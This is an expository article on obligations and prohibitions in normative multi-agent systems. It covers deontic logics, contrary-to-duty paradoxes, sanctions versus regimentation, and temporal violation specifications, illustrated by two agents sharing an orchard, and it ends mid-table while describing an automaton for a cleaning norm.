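# Obligations and prohibitions as formal norms for agents with conflicting goals in multi-agent simulations

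## Norms, goals and agents in a simulation

A normative multi-agent system is a computer system in which several agents act on their own decisions under norms about what they must do, must not do and may do. An agent is a program that perceives its surroundings, reacts to changes in them and pursues goals, such as a bidder in an online auction or a simulated driver at a crossroads. A norm is a rule that an agent can break. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) includes in its definition that agents can decide whether to follow the norms and that the system specifies how far agents may change them. The norms that apply to an agent in a given environment form its norm base.

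The field grew out of logic, law and the social sciences. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies notions such as obligation and permission, became an active research area with a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *von Wright's 1951 System and SDL*. In legal philosophy, Alchourrón and Bulygin argued in 1971 that the solutions a normative system yields for particular cases define it better than a list of its norms. Meyer and Wieringa applied the subject to computing in 1993. They objected that most specifications of computer systems excluded illegal behaviour and so could not state what should happen when it occurred. Social simulation developed separately. Robert Axelrod's models of how cooperation emerges, from 1984 on, led to many agent-based studies. In *(Social) Norms and Agent-Based Simulation* (2013),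 Andrighetto, Cranefield and colleagues judged nearly all of these studies ad hoc and expected progress from joining that tradition to the logic-based study of multi-agent systems. A first symposium on normative multi-agent systems met in April 2005 and drew papers from social scientists, computer scientists and logicians.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

Work on agents that learn or plan usually starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of one agent acting over time. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, and Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, both write it as a tuple (S, A, P, R). S is the set of states, where a state is the environment as the agent perceives it at one moment, whether as pixels, numbers or plain statements. A is the set of actions. P(s, a, s′) is the probability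 that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R is the numerical reward for taking a in s. The same action can have different effects. In one of Alcaraz's examples, an action moves the agent to a new state 5% of the time and otherwise leaves it where it was.

An agent's policy, π, gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Q(s, a) is the sum the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. Reinforcement learning finds a good policy by trial and error, as the agent acts, receives a reward and corrects its estimate of Q. These definitions don't include rules, and to state a rule a designer needs a way to describe what is true in a state. A labelled MDP provides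 this through a function L, which assigns to each state the simple statements true in it, such as "the light is red".

With more than one agent, the model becomes a Markov game, in which the next state depends on the actions of all the agents and each agent i has its own reward function Rᵢ. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, interpret Rᵢ as representing that agent's individual desires. Two agents' goals conflict when no joint policy (one policy for each agent) gives both of them the highest total reward they could reach. This can happen without either wishing the other harm, for example when both want the same apple. Conflict is usually partial. Agents may share an interest in some outcomes and compete over the rest, so that beyond a certain point one can gain only if the other loses.

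### An orchard beside a river

Suppose that two agents share an orchard beside a river, a cut-down and invented relative of the environment in which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran their experiments. Each agent owns one plot. An agent earns a reward of 1 for every apple it picks itself and nothing for the other's apples. Dirt builds up in the river over time, and the dirtier the river, the more slowly apples grow back in both plots. Agent 1 holds the role of cleaner and agent 2 does not. There are two norms:

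- *The plot norm.* Neither agent may pick in the other's plot.
- *The cleaning norm.* When more than 30% of the river is dirty, the agent in the cleaner role must clean it within 20 steps.

The plot norm can conflict with an agent's goal. For example, agent 2 may be at the boundary near the end of a run, with time to reach only one more apple. One is beside it in agent 1's plot, and the nearest in its own plot is five steps further away. With γ = 0.9, the apple in its own plot is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, against 1 for the apple in agent 1's plot, so reward alone favours stealing by 0.41. The same applies to agent 1 on the other side of the boundary. The agents' goals also conflict with each other, since the owner cannot pick an apple that the other has stolen.

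The cleaning norm gives a duty only to agent 1, though both agents benefit. Suppose cleaning takes agent 1 ten steps, in which it would otherwise have picked five apples, and the cleaner river yields eight extra apples, four for each agent (ignoring discounting). The orchard as a whole gains three apples, but agent 1 loses one, so it earns more reward by leaving the river dirty. Agent 2 gains four apples and has no duty that could conflict with its reward. If the cleaner river instead yields twelve extra apples, agent 1 gets six in return for the five it gives up. It will then clean for its own benefit, so an observer cannot tell from its cleaning whether it follows norms.

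### Must, must not and may

Deontic logic has a compact notation for such rules. An obligation, O(a|b), means that when b holds, a must hold or the agent must do a. A prohibition, F(a|b), means that when b holds, a must not hold and the agent must not do it. The plot norm becomes F(pick | in the other's plot), and the cleaning norm, without its limit of 20 steps, becomes O(clean | cleaner, and more than 30% dirty). One operator would be enough, because F(a|b) is equivalent to O(¬a|b), where ¬a means "not a". Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan keep both because they found it more natural to use prohibitions for things that must never happen and obligations for things an agent has to bring about.

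A full norm contains more than the notation shows. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) follows von Wright in requiring a complete prescription to state who does what, in what circumstances, and whether the act is obligatory, permitted or prohibited. In the cleaning norm, the "who" is a role, so if the agents swap roles, the duty passes to agent 2 without any change to the norm.

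Permission, P(a|b), means that a is allowed when b holds. On the weakest reading, it is the absence of a prohibition, so P(a) is true whenever O(¬a) is not. Such a permission cannot override another norm. Neufeld uses a stronger kind, an explicit permission that acts as an exception to a prohibition or obligation. For instance, drivers must not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right at one if it is safe. In the orchard, a designer could reward agent 1 for cleaning the river by permitting it to pick in agent 2's plot just afterward.

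An explicit permission matters even when nothing yet forbids the act, because it can limit a later prohibition. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre retell Bulygin's story of a king, Rex, who appoints a minister. The minister's commands are as binding as the king's but cannot change them. If Rex permits hunting on Saturday and the minister then bans it for the whole week, hunting on Saturday remains legal. If Rex had said nothing about hunting, the ban would have applied on Saturday too.

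A human reader can see that the permission in the right-turn rule is an exception to the prohibition, but a program needs something that connects turning with proceeding. Neufeld uses a constitutive rule, "turning right counts as proceeding", and suggests another for safety, under which moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. Constitutive rules only define what counts as what, often within a context, whereas obligations, prohibitions and permissions are regulative, meaning that they govern behaviour. In Alcaraz's example, taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing it, provided the person is not the manager. Ownership in the orchard also depends on a constitutive rule. The territories in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's environment carry visible markings that otherwise have no effect on how the simulation runs, and ground with one marking counts as agent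 1's plot. Without that rule, agent 2 could not violate the plot norm, whatever it picked.

### Goals, rewards and hard constraints

An agent has its own goals, but a norm applies to it whether or not it cares about the norm. Agent 1 has a duty to clean even if a dirty river suits it. On this distinction, Boella and colleagues cite the sociologist Göran Therborn, who separates action motivated by wanting to do the right thing from action aimed at some end.

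Rewards add up, so enough apples will outweigh any finite penalty, whereas an agent either complies with a norm or violates it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan define a social norm as a function that takes an agent's history and returns 1 if the agent has violated the norm and 0 if it has complied. Alcaraz criticises AJAR, a framework from the author's earlier work, on similar grounds, because it turns ethical judgements into numbers and combines them with the task reward. That may be acceptable in ethics, where people expect compromises, but it misdescribes norms, which are not negotiable preferences.

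In practice, norms and goals are harder to separate. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents subtract a penalty for each violation from their reward, so the norm becomes part of the total. The verdict of 0 or 1 is still useful, because the total doesn't show whether an agent broke the norm. A score of nine may come from nine apples collected without a violation, or from ten apples and a penalty of one.

A hard constraint is a limit that the agent cannot cross. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013) observe in *Regulated MAS* that a rule an agent cannot violate looks less like a norm and more like a physical law, such as the conservation of energy. Meyer and Wieringa's complaint also applies here, because a specification that rules out theft has no place for the rule that a thief must return the apple. Some constraints only look hard. Andrighetto and colleagues compare a train, which a passenger can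 board without a ticket at the risk of a penalty, with a metro station behind ticket barriers, but note that a determined passenger can break the barriers.

### Preventing violations or punishing them

A designer who wants agents to keep a norm can make violations impossible, which the literature calls regimentation, or leave them possible and attach a sanction, a penalty for the agent that commits one. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes such sanctions as essentially fines. Grossi and colleagues treat both methods as operations on a diagram of states and actions in which some states are labeled "violation". Regimentation deletes the arrows that lead into those states. Perfect enforcement by sanction keeps every arrow but changes the payoffs so that a lawful outcome has a higher payoff than any violation. The agent can still break the norm, but doing so would be irrational.

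Regimentation is the simpler method, and it makes a system predictable. ISLANDER, an early tool for specifying rule-governed "electronic institutions", uses it, so agents there can never violate a norm (Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues, *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, 2013). In the orchard, it would mean deleting the action "pick" wherever an agent stands in the other's plot. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes two drawbacks. Someone has to be able to make violations impossible, and doing so also stops an agent with a good reason to break the norm, such as a driver who needs to speed in an emergency.

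Building the barrier is hardest when the norm demands an action. Grossi and colleagues cite the duty to return library books within two weeks as a norm that no one can regiment. Andrighetto and colleagues argue that preventing a violation would require forcing the agent to act, which its autonomy rules out except in extreme cases. A simulation is arguably such a case, because its designer could disable all of agent 1's actions except cleaning once the river passes 30%. The river would then be cleaned without agent 1 having decided to clean it.

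Grossi and colleagues call a softer form of prevention a retarded precondition: the agent may act, and the system undoes the action if it results in a violation. In their example, a norm prohibits throwing a six. Plain regimentation has to forbid throwing the die at all, whereas the softer version allows the throw and undoes it only if it is a six.

Sanctions preserve the agent's choice but require a good deal of machinery. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) explains that agents that sanction others must be able to tell violation from compliance, decide on a suitable penalty and apply it. The designer also has to set the right amount. Agent 2 gains 0.41 from the theft at the boundary, so any immediate fine above 0.41 deters the theft if detection is certain. If the monitor catches only one theft in four, the fine has to exceed 1.64. Very large fines can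 also fail to deter, because an agent that has already incurred one may lose nothing more by further violations. Among people, fines can even increase violations by destroying the moral motive to comply, according to Andrighetto and colleagues, though an agent that maximises only reward has no such motive.

A simulator can deduct a fine itself, without fail, or leave the punishment to another agent. That agent needs a reason to punish, and its duty to do so is another norm it can violate. Grossi and colleagues analyze a small game between an agent and an enforcer. When the enforcer earns 1 for doing its duty and 0 for neglecting it, the game has a single Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither player gains by departing alone), in which both comply. But something has to guarantee the enforcer's payoff too, so the chain of enforcers ends only at a level where the system regiments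 every remaining norm (makes it impossible to violate) or enforces it automatically.

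## Logics of obligation and their hard cases

### Truth in all ideal worlds

Once a designer has written a norm base, a program has to work out what follows from it. Logicians cite and study standard deontic logic (SDL) more than any other system for doing this, and many later systems began as corrections to it. SDL adds one operator, O, to ordinary propositional logic. Op means that p is obligatory, where p can be any statement, such as "the river is clean". SDL defines prohibition through O, as before, and has only weak permission.

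The meaning of O is defined using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could go. Some of these worlds are ideal, meaning that everything obligatory happens in them, and Op is true when p is true in all the ideal worlds. In the orchard, the ideal worlds are the runs in which neither agent picks in the other's plot and agent 1 cleans the river on time. The actual run need not be ideal, so SDL can represent a violation as a case where Op is true but p is false.

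The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists three principles that SDL adds to ordinary logic:

- *Distribution.* If O(p → q) and Op, then Oq.
- *No conflicts.* If Op, then not O¬p.
- *Necessitation.* If p is provable, then Op. (Logicians accept this mainly as a convenience.)

The no-conflicts axiom holds because SDL assumes at least one ideal world. If p is true in all the ideal worlds, ¬p cannot be true in all of them.

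The same axiom turns any genuine conflict between norms into a contradiction. Suppose agent 1 also has a duty to guard its plot and never enter the river. Let e stand for "agent 1 enters the river". When the river is too dirty, the cleaning norm gives Oe and the guarding norm gives O¬e. But by the axiom Oe implies ¬O¬e, so the norm base is inconsistent, and in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

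Deleting the axiom does not help, because the other two principles are enough to make everything obligatory:

1. ¬e → (e → q) is provable for any statement q, since e and ¬e cannot both be true.
2. By necessitation, O(¬e → (e → q)).
3. By distribution, this and O¬e give O(e → q).
4. By distribution again, this and Oe give Oq.

Because q can be anything, agent 1 must now both pick every apple in the orchard and pick none. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, call this deontic explosion. No world contains both e and ¬e, so no ideal worlds are left, and any claim about all of them is trivially true.

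When duties conflict because of circumstances rather than logic, SDL can produce a duty that the agent cannot fulfil. In Plato's dilemma, a woman ought to meet a friend for dinner and ought to take her child to hospital in an emergency. The two duties are logically consistent, so SDL accepts both and infers a duty to do both, although she can only do one. If the designer adds the principle that whatever is obligatory must be possible, the contradiction returns.

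SDL also cannot represent an act as one that the norms leave unaddressed, because it classifies every statement as obligatory, forbidden or optional. It would therefore represent King Rex's permission to hunt on Saturday in the same way as his silence about hunting, although only the permission limits what his minister can ban.

### Chisholm's paradox in the orchard

A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force because an agent has violated another norm. Examples include duties to apologise, pay a fine, repair damage or return a stolen apple.

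In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that SDL cannot express such obligations properly. His example was a man who ought to go and help his neighbours, ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, ought not to tell them if he doesn't go, and in fact doesn't go. The problem also arises in the orchard if the designer adds a duty to compensate the victim of a theft and bans all other gifts of apples, because gifts would blur the record of who picked what. Let s stand for "agent 2 steals an apple from agent 1's plot" and r for "agent 2 hands an apple over to agent 1". Suppose that four sentences are true:

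1. Agent 2 ought not to steal.
2. It ought to be that, if agent 2 does not steal, it does not hand over an apple.
3. If agent 2 steals, it ought to hand over an apple.
4. Agent 2 steals.

These sentences don't contradict one another, and none of them follows from the rest. A good formalisation should have both properties. Sentences 1 and 4 are simply O¬s and s. In the two conditional sentences, O can stand either in front of the whole conditional or inside it, which gives four combinations:

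| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(¬s → ¬r) | s → Or | The four formulas are inconsistent |
| O(¬s → ¬r) | O(s → r) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| ¬s → O¬r | s → Or | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| ¬s → O¬r | O(s → r) | Sentences 2 and 3 both follow from the others |

The English wording suggests a combination of formulas that is inconsistent. By distribution, O¬s and O(¬s → ¬r) give O¬r, so agent 2 must not hand over an apple. By ordinary logic, s and s → Or give Or, so agent 2 must hand one over. The no-conflicts axiom doesn't allow both O¬r and Or.

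Writing the compensation duty as O(s → r) removes the contradiction but makes the duty trivial. Agent 2 steals in none of the ideal worlds, so any conditional that begins "if agent 2 steals" is true in all of them. O¬s therefore implies both O(s → r) and O(s → ¬r). Writing the ban on gifts as ¬s → O¬r has a similar effect. In SDL, a conditional is true whenever its condition is false, so s alone implies both ¬s → O¬r and ¬s → Or.

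Dropping the no-conflicts axiom would only cause an explosion, with a single theft making everything both obligatory and forbidden. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes a further defect, the pragmatic oddity, that affects even some consistent versions. If O¬s and Or both hold, so does O(¬s ∧ r). Agent 2 then has a single duty both to refrain from stealing and to hand over an apple for having stolen.

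### Conditional obligation

One of the most popular repairs treats conditional obligation, the O(a|b) of the previous section, as a basic notion instead of building it from O and "if". In 1969, Bengt Hansson gave it a meaning by ranking possible worlds from better to worse. O(a|b) is true if a holds in all the best worlds in which b holds, and a plain obligation Oa is true if a holds in all the best worlds overall.

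For the theft, a suitable ranking puts first the worlds in which agent 2 neither steals nor hands anything over. Worlds with a theft followed by a handover come next, and worlds with only one of the two come last. With this ranking, O¬s, O(¬r|¬s) and O(r|s) are all true, even in a world where agent 2 steals. None of them follows from the other two, because a different ranking could make any one of them false while keeping the others true.

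It is harder to get from O(r|s) to an instruction that agent 2 can act on. Factual detachment infers Or from O(r|s) and the fact that s. Deontic detachment infers O¬r from O(¬r|¬s) and the duty O¬s. A logic that allows both without restriction again yields the contradictory duties Or and O¬r. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians who favour deontic detachment often compromise by inferring Or only when s is settled, meaning that nothing can now change it. In a simulation an agent cannot undo past steps, so a theft is settled once it has happened. From then on, every world that is still possible includes the theft, and the best of these also include a handover.

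"Settled" needs a careful definition. In 2002 Carmo and Jones derived an agent's actual obligations from what is fixed given the agent's own decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that an agent could then escape a duty merely by deciding to violate it. This objection is especially strong for simulated agents, because a deterministic policy may fix a theft many steps before it happens. The designer should count the theft as settled only when no available action would avoid it.

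Even this definition doesn't suit duties about how to commit a violation. *Rational Monotony in I/O Logic* retells James Forrester's example, in which Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if he does, he ought to kill him gently. In a milder orchard version, if agent 2 steals, it ought to take only one apple. This duty has to guide agent 2 before the theft is settled, but an unconditional duty to take one apple at that stage would be a duty to steal. In *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited*, Won also uses a new puzzle, the CTD Trilemma, to challenge the common view that ranking worlds has dealt with Chisholm's problem.

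### Obligation as the avoidance of a violation

Alan Ross Anderson proposed defining obligation in terms of violation. Op ("p is obligatory") means □(¬p → V), where □ means "necessarily" and V means that an agent has violated some norm. Necessarily, then, if p does not hold, there is a violation. The only other assumption is that V is avoidable (¬□V). This definition suits simulations in which the designer has labelled some states as violations.

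Defining obligations this way does not repair Chisholm's paradox, because they still follow the same principles as in SDL. In the inconsistent combination, O¬r becomes □(r → V) and Or becomes □(¬r → V). Agent 2 either hands over an apple or doesn't, so a violation is certain either way, which contradicts the assumption that V is avoidable.

With a single label, everything also becomes obligatory after a violation. Once the theft is settled, V is settled too, so □(¬p → V) is true for every p. John-Jules Meyer's dynamic deontic logic (1988) has a related weakness. It treats an action as forbidden if performing it leads to a state in which V holds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a proof, partly based on work by Anglberger, that after a forbidden action every further action is also forbidden. Agent 2 would then commit a violation whether it handed over an apple or kept it. With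 a no-conflicts axiom added, the system implies that no action an agent can perform is ever forbidden. Separate labels for each norm, such as V-plot and V-compensation, would at least confine the settled label to the norm that agent 2 has already broken.

### Defeasible rules and input/output pairs

In defeasible deontic logic, a rule's conclusion holds unless a stronger or more specific rule overrides it. Hatschka and colleagues illustrate this with the rule that birds usually fly, where a special kind of rule called a defeater blocks the conclusion for penguins. The theorem prover SPINdle can compute what follows from a set of such rules, and few other deontic logics have a tool that does this.

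Daniel Bonevac applied a defeasible "if" to Chisholm's paradox in 1998. In the orchard version, O¬s and the ban on gifts support O¬r as long as nothing contradicts it. When agent 2 steals, the theft and the compensation norm support Or. Bonevac's logic gives precedence to conclusions that rest on facts, so it drops O¬r and leaves agent 2 with one clear instruction, to hand over an apple.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this may confuse violation with defeat. When a stronger norm overrides a weaker one, nobody has done anything wrong, whereas a violated norm stays in force and the agent is at fault. On this view, because agent 2 could have avoided the theft, it still has a duty not to hand over an apple, and the logic should show that it is breaking that duty too.

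Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot's fence scenario shows the difference between an exception to a ban and a rule that applies once the ban has been broken. A cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea may have a fence, and that fence can be any colour. Inland, a white fence is still a violation, although a less serious one than a fence of another colour. If a designer rewrites the rule about white fences as an exception ("a fence is allowed if it is white"), the original ban is weakened. The same mistake in the orchard would turn compensation into a price, so agent 2 could take as many apples as it was willing to pay for.

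Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, treats norms as neither true nor false. It stores each norm as a pair of a condition and a duty, then takes facts as input and outputs duties. For the theft, the pairs are (⊤, ¬s), (¬s, ¬r) and (s, r), where ⊤ is a condition that always holds. Given the input s, the simplest version of the logic outputs ¬s and r. This output is consistent and none of the pairs is redundant, but the pragmatic oddity recurs. If outputs also count as inputs, ¬s triggers the ban on gifts, and the contradiction between r and ¬r returns.

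Forrester's example is harder still, because the output contains both a duty not to steal and a duty to steal only one apple. The difficulty comes from strengthening of the input, the principle that a norm for all circumstances also applies in every special circumstance, including its own violation. *Rational Monotony in I/O Logic* studies a variant that replaces this principle with a weaker one. Rational monotony, in its usual form, extends a norm to a special circumstance only if the norms don't already exclude that circumstance. The plot norm excludes theft, so it would give no output when the input is a theft, and only the compensation duty would remain.

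### Norms as soft constraints with costs

In answer set programming, a programmer writes rules and a solver returns answer sets, which are collections of facts that satisfy the rules and contain nothing the rules don't support. A program can also include weak constraints. An answer set may violate these, but each violation adds a penalty at a stated level of importance. The solver minimizes the total penalty at the highest level first, then at the next level down, and so on.

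Hatschka and colleagues encode norms in this way. Their programs share a core that generates every combination of obligations, prohibitions and actions, then discards any in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent fails to take an obligatory action or takes a forbidden one. The core also puts a small penalty on every obligation and prohibition, so that the solver adds no unnecessary ones. An ordinary norm is a weak constraint that adds a larger penalty if the corresponding obligation is missing. For a contrary-to-duty norm, the penalty applies only if the agent has not done its first duty and the second obligation is missing.

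The encoding handles Ross's paradox, in which standard deontic logic (SDL) infers from "the letter ought to be mailed" that it ought to be mailed or burned. That inference is awkward because burning the letter would fulfil the second duty. The answer sets contain an obligation to mail the letter and none to burn it. In Plato's dilemma, the emergency is at level 3 and the dinner at level 2, and a hard rule excludes doing both. The single best answer set contains the obligation to help the child.

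Hatschka and colleagues list Chisholm's paradox without encoding it, but their method covers the theft. Suppose the designer puts the plot norm at level 3 and the two norms about handing over apples at level 2, and enters the theft as a fact. The core rules out any answer set containing a prohibition that the agent breaks, so none can contain the prohibition on stealing. The solver therefore incurs a penalty of 1 at level 3, but avoids any penalty at level 2 by including the obligation to hand over an apple. Agent 2 gets the right instruction without a contradiction. However, the only trace of the broken norm is the solver's penalty, from which a monitor would have to infer the violation.

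Hatschka and colleagues also acknowledge limits to the method. Costs and levels make all norms comparable, which may not suit every norm base. Duties to keep something true are cumbersome. For example, an agent that must keep a child dry has to plan for rain as well as avoid splashing the child. Simple norms can also need many constraints, as they did when the same group used the encoding to filter a Pac-Man player's moves.

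### What a particular agent ought to do

The formula Or means that a handover ought to happen, but it doesn't identify whose duty this is. Stit logic, named after "sees to it that", adds an agency operator, [α stit: A], which means that agent α sees to it that A. With this operator a designer can distinguish two norms about an apple in agent 1's plot. O¬[2 stit: picked] means that agent 2 ought not to see to it that the apple is picked. O[2 stit: ¬picked] means that agent 2 ought to ensure that the apple stays on the tree, which would require agent 2 to stop even agent 1 from picking it.

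The logic represents time as a tree, in which each branching point is a moment and each complete path is a history. An action is the set of histories that remain possible after the agent takes it, and an agent sees to it that A if A is true in all of them. Any action of one agent can occur together with any action of another. Agent 2 can see to it that it doesn't steal, but not that the apple stays unpicked, because agent 1 can still pick it.

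In 1993, Paul Bartha combined stit logic with Anderson's idea. In his system, an agent is obliged to see to it that A if it is settled that there is wrongdoing unless the agent does so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the Chisholm sentences are consistent in this system. But some norms seem to have no agent, such as the rule that a warning light ought to come on if a car's doors are open. In the orchard, "the river ought to be clean" would be such a norm if the designer had not given the duty to the cleaner.

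Placing O in front of a stit operator doesn't always capture what an agent ought to do, as an example from John Horty (2001) shows. An agent with $5 can keep it or gamble it, and gambling leaves the agent with either $10 or nothing. If more money is better, the best histories are those in which the agent gambles and wins. On the ideal-worlds reading, the agent therefore ought to gamble, even though it may lose everything. To avoid this conclusion, a logic has to compare the actions an agent can choose, including their bad outcomes.

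### Obligations derived from utilities

Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU) makes this comparison with probabilities. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define the value of an action K as

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) · max Q(K′),

where m is the present moment, the sum covers each moment m′ to which K can lead, and K′ is an action available at m′. The value is thus an average over what may happen next, on the assumption that the agent then acts as well as it can. An agent ought to see to it that A if every action with the highest value guarantees A. In Horty's example, with an even chance of winning, both options are worth $5 and the agent has no duty either way. If the chance of winning is 60%, gambling is worth $6 and becomes obligatory.

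EAU excludes conflicting obligations, as SDL does, because no action can guarantee both A and ¬A. The obligations it derives also depend entirely on the utilities. If apples are the only source of utility, agent 2 ought to steal at the boundary in the orchard. A fine large enough to deter the theft reverses this obligation.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas extend EAU from single actions to whole policies. An agent has a strategic obligation to ensure A if every optimal policy ensures A, where A can include a probability, such as "with probability at least 0.75, the drone never reaches the playground". To check an obligation, their program computes an optimal policy, removes from the MDP all actions outside that policy, and tests A on what remains. The reported checks each took 21 to 25 seconds on a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and more than 3 million transitions. The program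 examines only one optimal policy even if several are tied, so it can report an obligation that another optimal policy would not meet.

They also change policies that fail to meet an obligation. In their main example, a drone carries hazardous material to a hospital in high wind, so each move succeeds only 70% of the time. The reward favours a short route across a playground, but the designer requires the drone to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75. The most successful method raises the probability of avoiding the playground while it is below 0.75, and otherwise raises the expected reward. With this method, expected utility fell from 142 to almost 120, compared with just under 110 for a method that always pursued both aims equally. The obligation came from the designer. Under EAU's own definition, the original drone had no obligation to avoid the playground, because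 its optimal policy went there.

The contrary-to-duty check uses the same drone, with a high reward at a checkpoint. The drone ought to reach the checkpoint on its next move with a probability of at least 0.7. If the wind blows it north towards the playground instead, it ought to return to the start on the following move with a probability of at least 0.6. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas forced the drone north and tested the second obligation from there. Chisholm's contradiction does not arise because the two obligations apply at different moments.

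The test is easier than Chisholm's case in other ways. The wind blew the drone off course, so the drone did not choose to violate anything. A drone that picks the right action has arguably fulfilled a duty to have a 70% chance of success, even if the wind then interferes. The second obligation also exists only because returning to the start is the best way to earn the reward. In the orchard, handing over an apple after a theft earns agent 2 nothing, so without a sanction EAU would give agent 2 no duty to compensate agent 1.

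In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) look for the highest-reward policy among those that satisfy an obligation. Their algorithm starts with a compliant policy and revises it one state at a time. At each state it considers only actions that keep the probability of compliance high enough, and it changes the action only if this increases the expected reward. They prove that the process ends at a local optimum, a policy that no permitted change in a single state would improve. This can be far from the best policy. In a test with six states, the algorithm stopped at a value of 26.03, while the best possible was 78.71. Adding random changes helped, but with a stricter constraint even the best setting found the top policy in only 42 of 100 runs. The method also treats all other agents as part of the environment's randomness,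 so in the orchard, agent 2's obligations could change whenever agent 1 changed its behaviour.

Makarova and Abbas discuss a circularity in the approach. They keep the agent's mission, which has an explicit reward, separate from its obligations. But in EAU an obligation is whatever holds when the agent maximises some utility, so there must be a second, unstated reward behind each obligation. Earlier work proved that for some requirements about behaviour over time, no step-by-step reward can guarantee that an agent maximising it will comply. Makarova and Abbas suspect that the same is true of the probabilistic requirements in EAU. If so, the designer would have to assign a utility to each complete history, and the criterion for deciding which histories deserve a high one would itself be a logical statement of what ought to happen. To derive the plot norm from utilities, for example, the designer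 would have to give a low utility to the histories in which one agent picks in the other's plot, and would need the plot norm to identify them.

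## Obligations and prohibitions that extend over time

The formula O(clean | cleaner, and more than 30% dirty) omits the 20-step limit, and no single state of the orchard shows whether agent 1 has met that limit. When the river is dirty at step 50, agent 1 has violated the norm if the river passed 30% at step 10, but not if it did so at step 45. A designer therefore needs formulas that are true or false of a run, meaning the whole sequence of states.

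### Four operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs, adds formulas about time to ordinary logic. LTL describes infinite runs, but simulations end, so work on simulated agents often uses LTLf, the version for finite runs. In the examples below, d means that more than 30% of the river is dirty, c means that agent 1 finishes cleaning it, and a dash marks a step where neither is true.

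| Formula | Meaning | True at the start of | False at the start of |
|---|---|---|---|
| next c | c is true at the following step | –, c | c, – |
| eventually c | c is true now or at some later step | –, –, c | –, –, – |
| always d | d is true now and at every later step | d, d, d | d, –, d |
| d until c | c is true now or later, and d is true at every step before that | d, d, c | d, –, c |

A formula is true of a run if it is true at the run's first step. "d until c" is false if c never happens, but it puts no condition on d at the step when c happens or afterwards. At the last step of a run, "next" is false whatever follows it, because there is no next step. (Many papers write F for "eventually", which has nothing to do with the F of prohibition.)

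### Punctual, maintenance and achievement obligations

A punctual obligation requires statement a to be true at the same step as statement b. A maintenance obligation comes into force when b is true, and a must then be true at every step until a deadline, t. An achievement obligation also comes into force when b is true, but it requires a to be true only once before t. The deadline is also a statement that becomes true at some step, so it can be an event, such as sunset, or a time limit.

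Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, give each type a violation specification, a formula that is true of a run exactly when the agent has violated the norm:

| Type | Orchard example | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | Neither agent may pick in the other's plot | eventually (b ∧ ¬a) |
| Maintenance | When agent 1 starts cleaning, agent 2 must stay out of the river until agent 1 finishes | eventually (b ∧ (¬t until ¬a)) |
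| Achievement | When the river is more than 30% dirty, agent 1 must clean it within 20 steps | eventually (b ∧ (¬a until t)) |

The violation formulas come from negating a description of compliance. An agent complies with a punctual obligation if b → a always holds, so it violates the obligation if b is true at some point while a is false. The maintenance formula is true if a fails after the trigger and no later than the deadline. The achievement formula is true if a stays false from the trigger up to the deadline. This approach follows Anderson's idea of defining obligation through violation.

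One test case is a simulated merchant that gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. An achievement obligation requires it to reach the market before sundown once it has been at home, so the violation specification is eventually (home ∧ (¬market until sundown)). After training with a penalty for this violation, the merchant took a shorter, less profitable route and arrived in time.

In a finite run, an agent can fail to meet an achievement obligation without violating it. If the run ends before the deadline, t never becomes true, so the violation specification doesn't either. In a run of 1,000 steps, for example, agent 1 can ignore a river that passes 30% at step 985 without committing a violation. The designer could also treat the end of the run as a deadline, but agent 1 would then be at fault after having only a few steps to act.

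### The cleaning duty as an automaton

With d as the trigger and agent 1 as the cleaner, the violation specification of the cleaning norm is

eventually (d ∧ (¬c until t)).

LTLf has no clock, so something has to make t true at the right step. Suppose the simulator starts a timer when the river passes 30%, stops it when agent 1 finishes cleaning, and makes t true if the timer runs out.

To check the formula during a run, a program can convert the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite number of states and a rule that gives exactly one next state for each state and input. The input at each step is the set of statements true at that step. The automaton accepts a run if the run leaves it in a final state, and every LTLf formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula. The automaton for the cleaning norm needs three states. It starts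 in "idle", and its only final state is "violated".

| Current state | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | not d | Idle |
| Idle | d | Pending |
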